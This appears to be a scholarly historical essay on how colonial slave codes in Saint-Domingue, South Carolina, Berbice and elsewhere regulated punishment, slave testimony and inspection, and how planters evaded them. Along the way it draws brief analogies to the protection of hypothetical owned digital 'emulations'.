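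In December 1784, a royal ordinance for Saint-Domingue finally set a maximum of 50 lashes for ordinary beatings. Several British colonial laws set the limit at 39, from the biblical maximum of forty less one, and the order that Britain imposed on Trinidad in 1824 reduced it to 25 in a day. Such a rule is simple to apply if somebody is counting, but it does not control how hard the driver hits or what he uses. Burnard's *Hearing Slaves Speak* describes a case in Berbice in which a man called Laurence complained that his manager had flogged him over badly made fires. The Fiscal dismissed the complaint and told Laurence to attend to his duty, but he also forbade the manager to use a horsewhip. South Carolina's statute listed the horsewhip as an acceptable instrument.

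Several sections of South Carolina's Act set a limit of 20 lashes. The limit applies to constables, to the warden who held captured runaways, and to passers-by who stopped large groups of slaves on the road. No section limits the number of lashes an owner could give. This pattern makes sense if the legislators wanted to protect an owner's property from other people.

Burnard also recounts a case from Berbice in which a manager ignored the limit of 39 lashes. Somebody had fatally wounded the manager's favourite mare with an adze. According to a slave's account, the manager gave Jackson, who brought the news, about 150 lashes, put him in the stocks and then flogged him again. When Jackson said the beating would kill him, the manager allegedly replied, "if I kill you there is no law there for you." The manager suspected four other men, none of whom confessed, and kept them in the stocks every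 night for two weeks. They described hanging by their wrists from a beam with their toes barely touching the ground.

The figure of 150 lashes is an estimate, since a witness to such a beating is unlikely to keep an exact count. But even 75 would have been nearly twice the legal limit. The limit on lashes also did not restrict the two weeks in the stocks or the hanging by the wrists.

### Death under "correction"

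A law that lets owners whip people must also cover whippings that kill. South Carolina's Act fined anyone who wilfully murdered a slave £700 and barred him from public office for life. If the killer acted in sudden passion or "by undue correction", the fine was £350 and he could still hold office. A master who beat a slave to death therefore had a strong reason to claim he had meant only to punish.

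The phrase "moderate correction" comes from other southern laws, not from these provisions. North Carolina's 1774 act against the malicious killing of slaves did not apply to a slave "dying under moderate correction". Georgia's 1798 constitution punished the malicious killing of a slave like the killing of a white person, but made an exception for accidental death during "moderate correction".

The exception for deaths caused by "moderate" punishment would have been familiar to lawyers of the time from the English law on parents and schoolmasters. A beating that kills is hard to call moderate, but a sick child might die after a punishment that most children would survive, and the law treated such a death as an accident. On a plantation, however, punishment was used to force work from adults who could not leave. Nobody had set the number of strokes that counted as moderate, and jurors could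 judge a beating by what they and their neighbours did at home.

South Carolina drew a similar line for injuries. Anyone who castrated or burned a slave, cut out his tongue, put out an eye or inflicted "any other cruel punishment" owed £100, the same as the fine for teaching a slave to write. But the section exempted imprisonment, putting a slave in irons, and whipping or beating with a horsewhip, cowskin, switch or small stick. It set no maximum for any of these, so owners could tell from the exemption which kinds of violence were legally safe. South Carolina made the murder of a slave a capital crime in 1821. *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740* nevertheless describes the code's basic substance as characteristic of American slavery until the Civil War.

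### When managers could no longer flog women

In May 1823, the British colonial secretary, Lord Bathurst, told the colonies to stop flogging women, and Berbice wrote the ban into its slave ordinance of 1826. Akinkunmi closely read eleven complaints that slaves in Berbice and Demerara-Essequibo made to colonial officials between 1819 and 1830, and found that managers then increasingly punished women with the stocks and with solitary confinement in what slaves called the "dark hole" or "dark room", often with less food. One woman also spent several hours on a treadmill.

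Eleven complaints are too few to show how common each punishment was. The stocks were already in use by 1819, when the manager of one Berbice estate whipped two nursing mothers and locked a third young mother in them. The later cases are better evidence of how a manager could keep coercing enslaved people without a whip.

Three women on the Peter's Hall estate said in August 1829 that their manager and a doctor had accused them of faking illness. The manager then shut them in the dark room from seven on Monday morning until seven on Friday. He gave them salt dissolved in water, apparently as medicine, which they refused to drink. The official who heard their complaint dismissed it.

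A severe flogging could leave a worker unfit for the field, but a manager could also confine workers at night and still have their labor during the day. Lydia and Beckey, on an estate called Le Penitence, were confined at night and back in the field every morning. They had given birth two and three months earlier. In October 1829, Lydia complained that she had spent every night for three weeks in solitary confinement because she could not weed two rows of young cane a day. She could not reach her baby, and the milk soured in her breasts. Beckey said that she went into the dark room straight from the field at sunset, with no time to get her supper.

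A case from Georgetown in September 1829 shows how narrowly officials could read the new policy. Matilda, a cook, said that her master had beaten her with an umbrella stick for serving dinner late, then stripped her and burned her clothes. He admitted only to hitting her with a switch. A. W. Young, who handled such complaints as Protector of Slaves, dismissed the case. He lectured the master on the impropriety of striking a woman, "even with a slight switch", but did not mention the clothes.

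### Why the harm moved

The clearest example is a complaint that five women named Jacoba, Julia, Dorothea, Una and Effa brought to Young in October 1829. Their manager, a Mr Rush, had ordered them to spend a third day carrying megass, the fibre left over when a mill crushes sugar cane. They considered it the hardest work on the estate. Jacoba said they carried it from three in the morning until nine at night, an 18-hour day that would have been illegal even in South Carolina. Nelson, who supervised them at the mill, confirmed that the megass came out too fast.

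The women went to cut cane instead. Rush put them in the stocks for the morning and then in solitary confinement until the next day, and he repeated this from Saturday to Monday. He finally let them out between one and two in the morning and told them to carry megass again.

Young fined Rush 1,000 guilders, the lowest penalty, for giving two punishments on the same day, which the slave ordinance prohibited. He did not fine Rush for the excessive work. Rush could have obeyed the rule on punishments by using the stocks one day and solitary confinement the next, and the women would still have faced 18 hours at the mill.

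Rush was punishing the women to get the megass moved. The ban on flogging took away one way of forcing them, and the rule on double punishment made another harder to use. Neither rule reduced the amount of work he wanted or allowed the women to refuse it. A manager in that position will tend to use whichever remaining punishment is least trouble to him, and if a prohibition names particular acts, he can work out which others are still allowed.

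The substitute may still be an improvement. Many women would probably have chosen a night in the stocks over a flogging, which could scar them for life. Whether they suffered less overall depended on how long and how often managers used the alternatives, and a ban on whipping did not limit either.

The same argument applies to emulations if their owners also want more work than the emulations would freely do. If a statute made it a crime to cause an emulation pain, an owner who wanted more pages per hour from a translator could still isolate her, keep her on one dull task for months, or threaten to delete her. Banning each of these would help only until the owner thought of something else, and software offers many more ways to change a worker's circumstances than a plantation did.

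Broader wording leaves fewer gaps. The Code Noir covered "barbarous and inhuman" treatment, and South Carolina's Act covered any "cruel punishment" outside its list of exemptions. But a judge has to decide what is cruel, and colonial judges mostly came from the same social circles as the owners. A numerical limit such as 39 lashes takes less judgement to apply but is easier to work around. The five women at the mill might have gained more from a rule about the work itself, such as a limit on how fast the mill could run or a right to stop when the megass piled up.

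## Complaints, slave testimony and the trial of masters

A manager who ignored the limit on lashes had little to fear unless somebody reported him, and often only slaves had seen the flogging. How well the limit protected slaves therefore depended on how officials treated a slave who walked to town to complain.

### From the estate to the prosecutor

In the French colonies, article 26 of the Code Noir directed slaves with complaints to the royal prosecutor, whose office might be a day's walk away. A slave who set out without permission looked like a runaway, and his owner could report him as one. If he reached the prosecutor, his statement could start an investigation, but he could not give evidence (article 30) or bring the case himself (article 31).

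These articles worked together only if the slave's statement led the prosecutor to other proof. A slave could tell him where to look, and wounds were the best evidence he could find. An 18-hour workday left no trace by the time an official arrived. But even a wound did not show who had inflicted it, so the court still needed a free witness or an admission to identify that person.

### The Lejeune case

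In March 1788, fourteen slaves walked from a coffee plantation in Plaisance to Cap-Français, more than thirty kilometres away. Wood (2014), in *Across Oceans and Revolutions*, describes how they went to the town prison and asked for the "protection of the judicial system" against Nicolas Lejeune, their master's son. They accused him of twice burning slaves with a torch.

Officials went to the plantation and found two women, Zabeth and Marie-Rose, in chains with severe burns on their legs. Both soon died. The slaves' statement could serve only as a lead, but it had led officials to physical evidence, so the procedure had so far worked about as well as the Code allowed.

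Lejeune said that the women were poisoners, but the poison he offered as evidence turned out to be tobacco and rat droppings. Planters in the north had feared poison since the 1750s, when the authorities executed a runaway named Macandal for leading a poisoning conspiracy. Poisoning was hard to prove in court, so planters often tortured suspects privately, although the king had banned this again in 1712.

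The governor, Alexandre de Vincent, and the intendant, François Barbé de Marbois, wanted Lejeune convicted. Ghachem reports in *Prosecuting Torture* that they saw a "unique opportunity" to stop "the course of so many cruelties" with a single example. Lejeune's neighbours organised against them. On 23 March, residents of Plaisance wrote to the two administrators on his behalf and asked that the slaves who had denounced him receive fifty lashes each. That was the legal maximum for an ordinary beating, and it would have punished the slaves for making a complaint that the law allowed.

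A statement in Nicolas's name followed four days later, signed by his father because Nicolas had fled. It argued that a master needed absolute power over his slaves, since only their fear of it kept them from killing him. On this view, a court that took the slaves' side put every white person in the colony at risk. That same day, the administrators sent local commanders a directive that called Nicolas "guilty of this atrocity", although no court had tried him. The commanders' men did not catch him.

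The Chamber of Agriculture at Cap-Français wrote in April, and planters from across the northern province sent a petition six days later. In May, Lejeune's father asked the court to let him intervene. He played down the burns and accused Montarand, one of the investigators, of murdering the women.

The trial court dismissed the charges, and the prosecution appealed. Wood writes that planter-dominated public opinion intimidated a court of fourteen judges into absolving Lejeune despite ample evidence against him. The vote may have been close. Vincent and Marbois reported afterwards that seven or eight judges had been "favorable", without saying to which side. Ghachem thinks they meant the prosecution's, because they also suggested that the intendant would probably have cast the eighth and deciding vote for conviction.

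If he is right, about half the judges were ready to convict without slave testimony, so the bar on it did not make the acquittal inevitable. But it gave the other judges a respectable legal reason to do what their neighbours wanted. They could acquit Lejeune by finding the proof insufficient, without having to say that burning women was acceptable.

The administrators' motives were mixed too. They expressed horror at the torture, but they also thought that such cruelty would cause a revolt, while Lejeune thought it prevented one. In August 1791, slaves in the same northern province rose and began the Haitian Revolution. The uprising doesn't settle which of them was right, since the rebels had plenty of other grievances. The fourteen complainants still belonged to the Lejeune family, because only a conviction could have led to their confiscation.

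### How rarely a master stood trial

In his research, Ghachem came across only four other prosecutions of masters or overseers under the Code's articles on mistreatment, torture and killing.

- In January 1724, the court at Petit-Goâve convicted a master who had burned a woman's feet and legs so badly that she died. It fined him and sent him to prison for three months.
- In September 1726, the court at Léogane sentenced a slave driver to three years in the galleys for killing a slave "in a fit of anger".
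- In March 1780, the court at Port-au-Prince sentenced a colonist to whipping, branding and the galleys for life. He had cut the throats of two runaways whom he had captured.
- In 1788, shortly before the Lejeune case, the administrators dealt with a planter named Maguero. They did not explore an allegation that the number of slaves on his plantation had fallen from twenty-five to three.

The colonist of 1780 had apparently killed other people's slaves, and he was punished far more heavily than the master who burned his own slave to death. His conviction was still unusual, because whites in the French islands had been exempt from liability for killing runaways since 1673.

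The true number of prosecutions was certainly higher than five. Ghachem mentions in his notes proceedings against one Cassarouy, which the high court at Cap-Français annulled in the early 1770s. In the first half of the century, officials also periodically destroyed the records of slaves' criminal trials on royal orders, and evidence about masters may have been lost with them. In December 1785, the king in effect pardoned all earlier crimes against slaves that were not yet being prosecuted. But even fifty prosecutions in a century would have been very few for a colony that had nearly 500,000 slaves by the early 1790s, as Saint-Domingue did.

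One conviction missing from the list shows unusually clearly how judges treated slaves' evidence. The Archives parlementaires' *Dénonciation d'un crime affreux commis à Saint-Domingue* prints the judgment against Jean-Honoré Mainguy, a planter in the south of the colony. Deschamps Dupuy denounced him, and the lower court at Petit-Goâve heard at least thirteen witnesses, some of them free people of colour, and then four of Mainguy's slaves. In August 1789 the court found him guilty of cruelty, fined him 3,000 livres, barred him from running a plantation and banned him from the district for nine years.

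Mainguy appealed to the colony's Superior Council. The judges threw out the four slaves' statements because he owned the slaves, and also threw out those of Deschamps Dupuy and two others. On the remaining evidence, they still found that he had beaten his slaves with sticks, wounded them with scissors and a machete, torn them with his teeth, and made others burn them with hot irons or coals. They raised the fine to 10,000 livres, banished him from the whole colony for nine years and barred him for life from owning slaves.

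A planter could lose his case even without slave testimony if enough free people knew what he had done and were willing to say so. The Council punished Mainguy more severely than the lower court had, but it also ordered that court never again to take slaves' depositions against their masters, citing a royal ruling of 1738. This order was stricter than article 30, which let a judge hear slaves in order to find other evidence, and it made masters like Mainguy harder to convict.

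Jérôme Pétion denounced the judgment to the French National Assembly in August 1790, on behalf of an antislavery society. He said that one of Mainguy's slaves had died and five had permanent injuries, yet the fine went to the king and the victims got nothing. He argued that article 30 amounted to advising masters to be cruel but to let only slaves see it.

In Louisiana, despite the edict of 1724, the Superior Council as a rule showed no interest in investigating masters who neglected, tortured or murdered their slaves, according to the OI Reader's *Why Judicial Testimony?*

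### Clearing oneself by oath in South Carolina

South Carolina's legislators thought slaves were capable of telling the truth. Their Negro Act of 1740 (*An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, The Statutes at Large of South Carolina, 2016) let slaves give evidence without an oath against other slaves and free Black people (sections 13 and 14). The justices and freeholders who tried these cases decided how much weight to give it. A slave's testimony could therefore help get another slave hanged, but a slave could not testify against a white man who had beaten him.

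Section 39 was meant to stop owners from doing as they liked when no other white person was around. If somebody killed, maimed or beat a slave contrary to the Act, and no white person was present or one was present but would not testify, the law presumed that the owner, or whoever was in charge of the slave, was guilty. This put the burden of explaining an injury on the person best placed to explain it, without requiring a slave to testify.

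The same section then let the owner produce evidence of his innocence or "by his own oath clear and exculpate himself". If he swore, the court had to acquit him unless two witnesses clearly proved the offence, and the section covered the very cases where two acceptable witnesses were least likely to exist. Under the common law of the time, a defendant could not normally testify on oath at his own trial. An owner accused of killing a slave therefore had an advantage he would not have had if accused of killing a white neighbour.

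In *State v. Raines*, decided in May 1826, the Court of Appeals of South Carolina reviewed the case of a man convicted of manslaughter for killing a slave. The trial judge had refused to let him swear to his innocence. Murdering a slave had carried the death penalty since 1821, and the court considered the objection that a man on trial for his life would find perjury "irresistible", so that the privilege "destroys the act". It conceded that this might often happen, but kept the oath.

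Its reasoning was that owners and slaves still spent days or weeks out of sight of other white people. If a slave died by accident then, an innocent owner would have no other way to show how it had happened. That is a fair worry about an innocent owner, but it assumes that nobody else saw the death. Other slaves might well have seen it, and the court could have heard from them as well as the owner if the law had allowed it.

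The court also held that it could not sentence Raines for manslaughter, because South Carolina's statutes had replaced that crime with separate offences carrying lighter penalties when the victim was a slave. It observed that nobody in the state had ever been convicted of manslaughter for killing a Black person.

### Direct hearings in Berbice

A revolt led Berbice's officials to take slaves' complaints more seriously than most officials did. In 1763, when the colony was Dutch, slaves drove out the white population for more than a year. The directors' report put most of the blame on cruel planters and cited letters in which the rebel leader Coffij singled out the manager of his own plantation.

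Rose (2020), in *Authorities' responses to violence against enslaved Africans*, finds that court cases about abuse rose suddenly after the revolt. In 1765, the council removed a manager named Visser and fined him 150 guilders for seriously injuring three children. It fined another manager, Chardar, 250 guilders and banished him for seven years for hanging a girl called Bethje by her hands for five days.

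In 1768, several slaves fled to neighbouring estates and reported that their manager, Eckard, had punished a man named Jacob so severely that he died. After this and a similar death, the council made it an offence to give a beating that killed within 24 hours, and promised a third of the fine to whoever reported it. Eckard's wife protested that the ordinance left unclear whether the informer had to be white. She expected slaves to invent accusations for the money. The council summoned her to answer for her defiance.

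In Rose's view, colonial courts looked into violence against slaves when it cost another owner money, when owners and officials clashed over who had the right to punish, or when it might cause unrest. She does not conclude that Berbice had become humane. On Curaçao, where no comparable revolt had shaped policy, a planter went to court in 1775 because a neighbour had maimed his slave Sibedie, who lost an ear. The planter wanted compensation for himself, for the lost working hours and the fall in Sibedie's value.

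The British kept the Dutch office of Fiscal when they took over Berbice. Slaves there could not go to court, but they could complain to the Fiscal, and from 1819 his clerks wrote down what they said. He questioned the manager and often other slaves before ruling. Burnard explains that the Fiscal took a third of all fines until 1814 and later earned about £8,000 a year in salary and fees, more than any other official in the colony. He also fined owners whenever a slave brought a case against them, whatever the result. Unlike the French prosecutors, he therefore had a reason to welcome complaints, but these fines gave him no reason to uphold them.

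The Fiscal dismissed most complaints. AAIHS's *Surviving Slavery*, a review of Randy Browne's history of Berbice, reports Browne's estimate that about 70 per cent failed. The Fiscal mixed socially with leading planters and generally shared their views. Burnard quotes, as typical of the office's attitude, a letter to the governor claiming that nine complaints in ten came from "the most indolent and worthless slaves on the estate".

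Allowing slaves to testify did not always help the complainant either. A slave named Billy told the Fiscal that his master, Richard Bell, had ordered a carpenter to measure a dying slave for his coffin while the dying man looked on. Nobody disputed this, and the Fiscal reprimanded Bell for lack of feeling. Billy also said that Bell had ordered him flogged when he was too ill to work. The carpenter, a slave named Demerara, testified that Billy was strong but lazy, and the Fiscal ordered Billy punished.

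In another case, 22 men complained of overwork, unreasonable floggings and interference with their wives. Their owner, L. F. Gallez, answered with the testimony of an elderly driver, April, who said the men worked badly. The Fiscal dismissed the complaint as "frivolous" and made the men beg Gallez's pardon. Demerara and April may have believed what they said, but both still had to live under the men they were testifying about, and April's position as driver depended on Gallez.

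### Twenty managers

Of several thousand complaints in the Fiscal's records, 73 per cent concerned 20 managers, and 55 per cent concerned 10. In 1824–25, 768 slaves, or roughly one in 26 in the colony, took action against their masters, yet nearly three quarters of the plantations produced no complaints.

Burnard infers that most managers were able to settle disputes on the estate, and that complaints came from places where compromise had broken down. That may be true of many estates, but others might have produced no complaints because the slaves were too frightened, lived too far from the Fiscal, or had seen the last man who complained punished. A cluster of complaints is therefore better evidence of a bad manager than an absence of complaints is of a good one. An official looking for the worst estates could have started with those 20 names, but he would have needed some other way to check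 the estates that produced no complaints.

Complaints sometimes drew the attention of influential whites to a manager's conduct, and occasionally led to his removal. According to AAIHS, the Fiscal also supported slaves' claims to food, clothing and property, probably so that they would pursue their quarrels through legal channels rather than revolt. A complaint could also damage an owner's reputation, but most abusive owners seem to have escaped punishment.

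Slaves used the hearings to say what they were owed. From their statements, Burnard reconstructs a fairly consistent list: work within their strength, enough food and clothing, free Sundays and holidays, care in sickness, and no punishment for those who did their tasks and obeyed the rules. *A voice for slaves* (Burnard, 2018) argues that women went to the Fiscal with equally definite expectations. The historian Emilia Viotti da Costa describes these expectations, which did not simply repeat statute, as an unwritten contract in which slaves recognised obligations to their owners and expected their owners to meet obligations in return.

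It is harder to know how sincerely they accepted their side of it. Quamy, who spoke for Gallez's 22 men, began by saying "we know we are purchased to work". Burnard thinks such statements suggest that slaves accepted their masters' right to control them and mostly protested against particular injustices. But he points out that both sides shaped their testimony to please the Fiscal. Quamy might have been flogged for complaining, so he had good reason to begin by sounding obedient, and his opening words are weak evidence of what he believed. His list of grievances is better evidence because he took a risk by presenting it.

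### Going back to the estate

Scipio complained that his manager had forced him to work while he was ill, and lost his case. The Fiscal told him that slaves were free to bring grievances but that officials had a duty "to punish false accusations". He then had Scipio flogged on his own plantation, in front of the other slaves, as an example. Although the Fiscal strongly disapproved of owners who punished slaves for complaining, he claimed the right to do so himself, and in this case he made little distinction between a false complaint and one that the slave had failed to prove.

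About seven in ten complaints failed, so a slave had to think about what would follow a defeat. Telemachus and Caroline accused their manager of causing the death of their young daughter Elizabeth by raping her. After a long investigation, the Fiscal accepted that she had died of "nervous debility" and dismissed the case. Telemachus did not believe the white doctors, but he had to go back to the plantation.

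South Carolina's legislators had foreseen this danger in one kind of case. Under the 1740 Act, a person who claimed to be legally free could sue through a guardian, and the court made the alleged owner post a bond, which he would forfeit if he hid or abused the claimant before judgment. A claimant who lost went back to the owner without this protection, and the court could first order any physical punishment short of death or mutilation.

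An owned emulation might have more trouble making a complaint than the fourteen slaves of Plaisance. They could walk to Cap-Français, but she could reach an outside official only over a connection that her host controlled. A full log might record what her owner had done to her and when, which could be much better evidence than scars, but the host would hold the log. An owner who learned of her complaint could also delete her and restart a copy saved the day before, which would remember neither the complaint nor the reason for it.

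The most useful remedy in the Berbice records went to Klaas, whose owner, a prominent planter named Colonel Nixon, had sold him to a sugar estate 25 miles from New Amsterdam, the colony's capital. Klaas looked after his elderly mother in New Amsterdam, and she testified for him. The Fiscal ruled that Klaas could choose his own owner, so he did not have to return to the man he had complained about.

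## Protectors of slaves, punishment registers and planter resistance

Inspection is supposed to find mistreatment without waiting for the victim to complain. In 1788, when colonial assemblies were passing humane slave laws, the poet William Cowper asked in a letter who would enforce them: "The planters will not, and the Negroes cannot." The *Anti-Slavery Monthly Reporter*, an abolitionist periodical, reprinted the letter in March 1829.

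After 1823, Britain tried to provide slaves with protectors. The foreign secretary, George Canning, told the Commons in 1824 that MPs expected slavery to end through "a gradual and general improvement in the condition of the slaves", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. London could impose its policy directly only in the crown colonies, which had no elected assemblies. According to Hansard, it began with Trinidad in March 1824, followed by Demerara in September 1825, St Lucia, the Cape and Berbice in 1826, and Mauritius in February 1829.

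The governor of Mauritius signed an earlier ordinance on 1 September 1827. Most of its fines are blank, and its last article delayed enforcement until a month after instructions arrived from London. When the crown repealed the colonies' separate laws in 1830, it listed the Mauritius ordinance of 7 February 1829 but not this one. The 1827 text was therefore probably a draft that never took effect, so it is evidence of what officials planned, not of how anyone was treated.

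### The Protector's office

The Council of Government of Berbice set out the duties of a Protector of Slaves in *An Ordinance for Promoting the Religious Instruction* on 25 September 1826. In February 1830 an order in council, a law that the king made on his ministers' advice, replaced the local versions in all six crown colonies. Hansard's *Condition of the Slaves in the West Indies* prints the order's text. The table compares these two laws with the Mauritius draft.

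| | Berbice, 1826 | Mauritius draft, 1827 | Six crown colonies, 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be Protector | Nobody with an interest in a plantation or field slaves | The chief prosecutor, under a similar bar, unless the king chose someone else | Nobody with an interest in any slave |
| Who kept a punishment book | Every estate, and anyone in charge of a gang of more than six | Plantations with more than 20 slaves | Every manager of farm or factory slaves |
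| What went into it | Every punishment | Every punishment of a woman; for men, anything above three lashes | Every punishment |
| Sworn returns | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Half-yearly |
| Penalty for a false entry | 300 guilders | A fine left blank, one to six months in prison, or both | £10 to £500, one to twelve months in prison, or both |
| Slave whose complaint failed | No rule | Punishment at the discretion of the Protector or court | Punishment only if the complaint was baseless and the motive bad |

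The Berbice Protector earned 14,250 guilders a year and could take no fees. He could not hold a mortgage on a plantation or act as a planter's manager, trustee or executor. If he acquired such an interest, even through his wife, he lost his post automatically. The colony held back his salary each half-year until he had sworn to a report on his work. The governor then had to send the report to London.

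His deputies were much less independent. In each district the civil magistrate served as Assistant Protector. If he ran an estate himself, the ordinance required him to submit a copy of his own punishment book and swear to it, perhaps before another Assistant Protector who also ran an estate. These magistrates also collected everyone else's returns. No clause required the Protector or his assistants to inspect estates.

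The Protector could sue on a slave's behalf over freedom or property. But prosecuting managers for illegal punishments was still up to the Fiscal, who kept half of each fine and dismissed most slaves' complaints.

The 1830 order dealt with several of these faults. Protectors now had to investigate any injury to a slave that came to their notice, and to sue or prosecute where it seemed expedient. They received a third of the fines. They could no longer judge complaints, which separated the slave's advocate from the judge. Courts had to admit slaves' testimony, although they could consider a witness's "servile condition" when deciding how far to believe him.

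Slaves did sometimes get help. McMillan (2023), in *They are ultimately to feel the benefit of change*, describes a field worker named Charlotte who went to Charles Elliot, the Protector for Demerara and Essequibo, in June 1831 to ask for lighter work. She had a bad sore on her leg and had borne seven children. Elliot spoke to her owner, who agreed to reconsider her tasks. But McMillan judges that the legal system for handling such complaints failed in the end. Elliot seems to have thought so too, since in 1832 he called his own office a delusion.

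Even a conscientious Protector had to apply the law, which let creditors sell people. L. F. Gallez, whose men had complained about him four years earlier, was in debt, and in November 1828 a court in Berbice ordered the sale of some of his slaves. According to the *Reporter*, the whole workforce of more than 200 fled into the forest. The authorities sent the Fiscal and the Protector to persuade them to submit, and a few days later boats carried off those marked for sale. The ordinance stopped courts from selling husbands, wives and children under 16 separately if they had the same owner, but it did not protect ties to grown children, brothers, sisters or friends.

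### The punishment book

A manager in Berbice could give a man at most 25 lashes, and he had to wait until after sunrise on the day following the offence. One free person had to watch, besides those who ordered and carried out the flogging. If no free person could come within 24 hours, six slaves could watch instead.

The free witness was probably an overseer who worked for the manager. Six slaves had less reason to protect the manager, but their evidence was harder to use. The ordinance gave slaves a right to testify only if a clergyman or licensed religious teacher had certified that they understood an oath, and it gave them no such right in cases where a free person might face death.

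The manager had to record each punishment in a book within 48 hours, giving the offence, the time and place, who had ordered it and who had inflicted it. For a flogging, he also had to record the witnesses and the number of lashes. Every January and July he took a copy to the Assistant Protector and swore that the book was accurate. A manager who had punished nobody had to swear to that instead.

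The fines gave a manager little reason to record floggings honestly. An illegal flogging cost 900 guilders, while omitting it from the book or falsifying the entry cost 300. Suppose he gave 40 lashes. If he wrote down 40, he gave officials the proof to fine him 900 guilders. If he wrote down 25, he owed 1,200, but only if somebody found out. Leaving aside the risk of a perjury charge, lying was cheaper unless the chance of discovery was above 75 per cent. He could also refuse to make a return, which cost another 300. The order of 1830 largely corrected this by putting false entries and illegal floggings on the same scale of penalties.

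Some rules relied less on the manager's word. If a slave died suddenly or soon after a punishment, nobody could bury the body until a doctor and a magistrate, or another respectable inhabitant, had examined it. The Mauritius draft also had a good rule that if a slave showed fresh marks of a beating and gave a precise and probable account of it, the owner had to prove on oath that he was not responsible or that the beating was legal. South Carolina's act of 1740 had used a similar presumption, but there the owner's oath normally acquitted him, whereas judges under the Mauritius draft could disbelieve him. However, the draft also let judges punish a slave whose complaint they thought unfounded, so a slave with real bruises and a muddled story might have been beaten again.

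### Nearly 7,000 punishments

Burnard finds that the Berbice returns for one six-month period recorded nearly 7,000 punishments among about 20,000 slaves. About a fifth of all slaves received at least one. A quarter of the punishments, about 1,750, were whippings. Burnard estimates that managers flogged roughly 7 per cent of male slaves in that time. If about half the slaves were male, those men must have received two or three floggings each on average.

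The number of punishments recorded varied widely between managers. John Ross, who was in charge of 440 slaves, recorded 137 punishments in one four-month period and 13 in the next. H. E. Hockin, who owned 309, recorded 16 and then 14. Hockin's figures suggest a consistent practice. Ross may have changed his methods, come to the end of a hard season, or stopped recording some punishments, but we can't tell which from the returns alone.

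The recorded offences mostly concerned work. In 1827–28, managers punished 4,530 cases of bad work, 1,346 of disobedience or insolence, and 300 of refusing to work, against 310 thefts. "Bad work" was the manager's description, and it would have covered both a man who could not finish an impossible task and one who had slept all afternoon.

A comparison with neighbouring Demerara shows that such totals can be misleading. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, read out the Demerara figures in a May 1833 speech, printed in Hansard's *Ministerial Proposition for the Emancipation of Slaves*.

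| Colony and period | Slaves | Recorded punishments | Yearly rate per 100 slaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berbice, one six-month period | about 20,000 | nearly 7,000 | about 70 |
| Demerara, 1829 | 61,627 | 17,359 | 28 |
| Demerara, 1830 | 59,547 | 18,324 | 31 |
| Demerara, 1831 | 58,000 | 21,656 | 37 |

Burnard thinks that slaves were worse off in Demerara, where more of them grew sugar, although Berbice appears about twice as harsh if the punishment records are taken at face value.

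Managers in Demerara and Berbice may have flogged slaves at nearly the same rate. Most of the gap in recorded punishments would then lie in lesser ones, such as an hour in the stocks, which a manager could easily leave out of the book or not think of as punishments at all. Demerara's managers reported 199,500 lashes in 1831. If they kept to the legal maximum of 25 per flogging, they carried out at least 7,980 floggings, or 37 per cent of all punishments, compared with a quarter in Berbice. If the average flogging was 20 lashes, which is only a guess, there were about 17 floggings a year for every 100 slaves, almost the same rate as the Berbice returns imply.

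The rise in Demerara between 1829 and 1831 is ambiguous for the same reason. Managers may have become harsher, or the stricter order of 1830 may have made them keep better records. An official who treated every increase as a failure would have penalised estates that had started to report honestly.

The true number of punishments was almost certainly at least as high as the number managers reported, since they had no obvious reason to invent floggings. A Protector could also have used the returns to decide which estates to visit first, including some where slaves were too frightened to complain. But he could not learn from them how hard the driver had hit, whether the rations had arrived, or what had happened to servants in town households, most of which did not have to keep a punishment book.

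An emulation's log could be misleading in the same way if the host chose the categories, since the host might record a week of isolation as maintenance. An inspector would need access to the underlying record of the emulation's experiences, and some assurance that the host had not altered it.

### French and Spanish owners

Many owners preferred to block a law before it took effect. On 3 December 1784, the French crown issued an ordinance regulating the attorneys and managers who ran estates in Saint-Domingue for absentee owners. It required them to keep registers of each estate's work and produce and of its slaves' births and deaths, which would help an owner in France find out whether his manager was cheating him. The ordinance also restricted working hours, required garden plots and care for pregnant women, and limited whippings to 50 lashes.

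Planters were outraged, and the high court at Cap-Français refused to register the ordinance. Colonial courts applied a royal law only after registering it, so judges who sympathised with planters could obstruct the king without openly defying him. On 23 December 1785 the crown issued a revised version that kept much of the protection but put more weight on the slaves' duty to respect and obey their managers. The crown abolished the Cap-Français court in 1787 and moved its business to Port-au-Prince. Planters had won softer wording and a year's delay, but the law survived. The Lejeune case of 1788 showed that they could still defeat it at trial.

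Spanish owners were more successful in resisting regulation. The royal instruction of 31 May 1789 set out an inspection system that was in some ways more ambitious than the British one. Owners had to submit a yearly list of their slaves and report any death or disappearance within three days, so that officials could investigate a suspected killing. Priests who visited estates to teach and say mass were to report abuses in confidence, and other visitors were to inspect each estate three times a year. The instruction also capped floggings at 25 lashes.

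Owners in Havana, Caracas, New Orleans and elsewhere protested. In January 1790, Havana's sugar planters warned that slaves who heard of the new rules would stop obeying and might revolt. Officials in several places held back publication. In 1794 the Council of the Indies, which advised the king on his American empire, recommended suspending the instruction's effects, and the crown did so without formally repealing it. Owners therefore did not have to admit the inspectors, though officials could still cite the instruction as a humane law.

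The planters' warning had some basis, since rumours of royal protection did sometimes set off revolts. But it was also very convenient for the planters, because if slaves could not safely learn that a limit on flogging existed, they could not report an owner who broke it.

### The colonial assemblies

The British colonies with elected assemblies, including Jamaica and Barbados, had more power to resist than the crown colonies. In 1824 Canning listed three ways to deal with Jamaica: force, restrictions on its shipping, and "temperate, but authoritative admonition". He chose admonition. By Stanley's account, every colony with an assembly rejected the measures of 1824. In 1826 the government sent them eight draft bills, and no colony adopted any of them.

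Some assemblies passed laws that appeared to comply but set up "councils of protection" in place of an independent Protector, and staffed them with magistrates who owned slaves. Stanley called this "a species of compliance worse than a mockery". In Jamaica, he said, a slave who complained of an unjust punishment had to convince two such magistrates, and they could have him flogged again if they thought his evidence insufficient, even if he had acted in good faith. If a jury found a master guilty of atrocious cruelty, the court could sell the slave, but the master received the money.

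Stanley was arguing for abolition and had reason to make the assemblies look bad. He conceded that they had improved slaves' physical conditions in some respects and had done something about Sunday work and markets. But evidence from the planters' side supports his main charge. In December 1828, the *Jamaica Gazette* printed a letter from London advising the colonists "to gain time" by correcting old abuses every so often. That same month, according to the *Reporter*, Jamaica's assembly re-enacted unchanged a slave law that London had disallowed.

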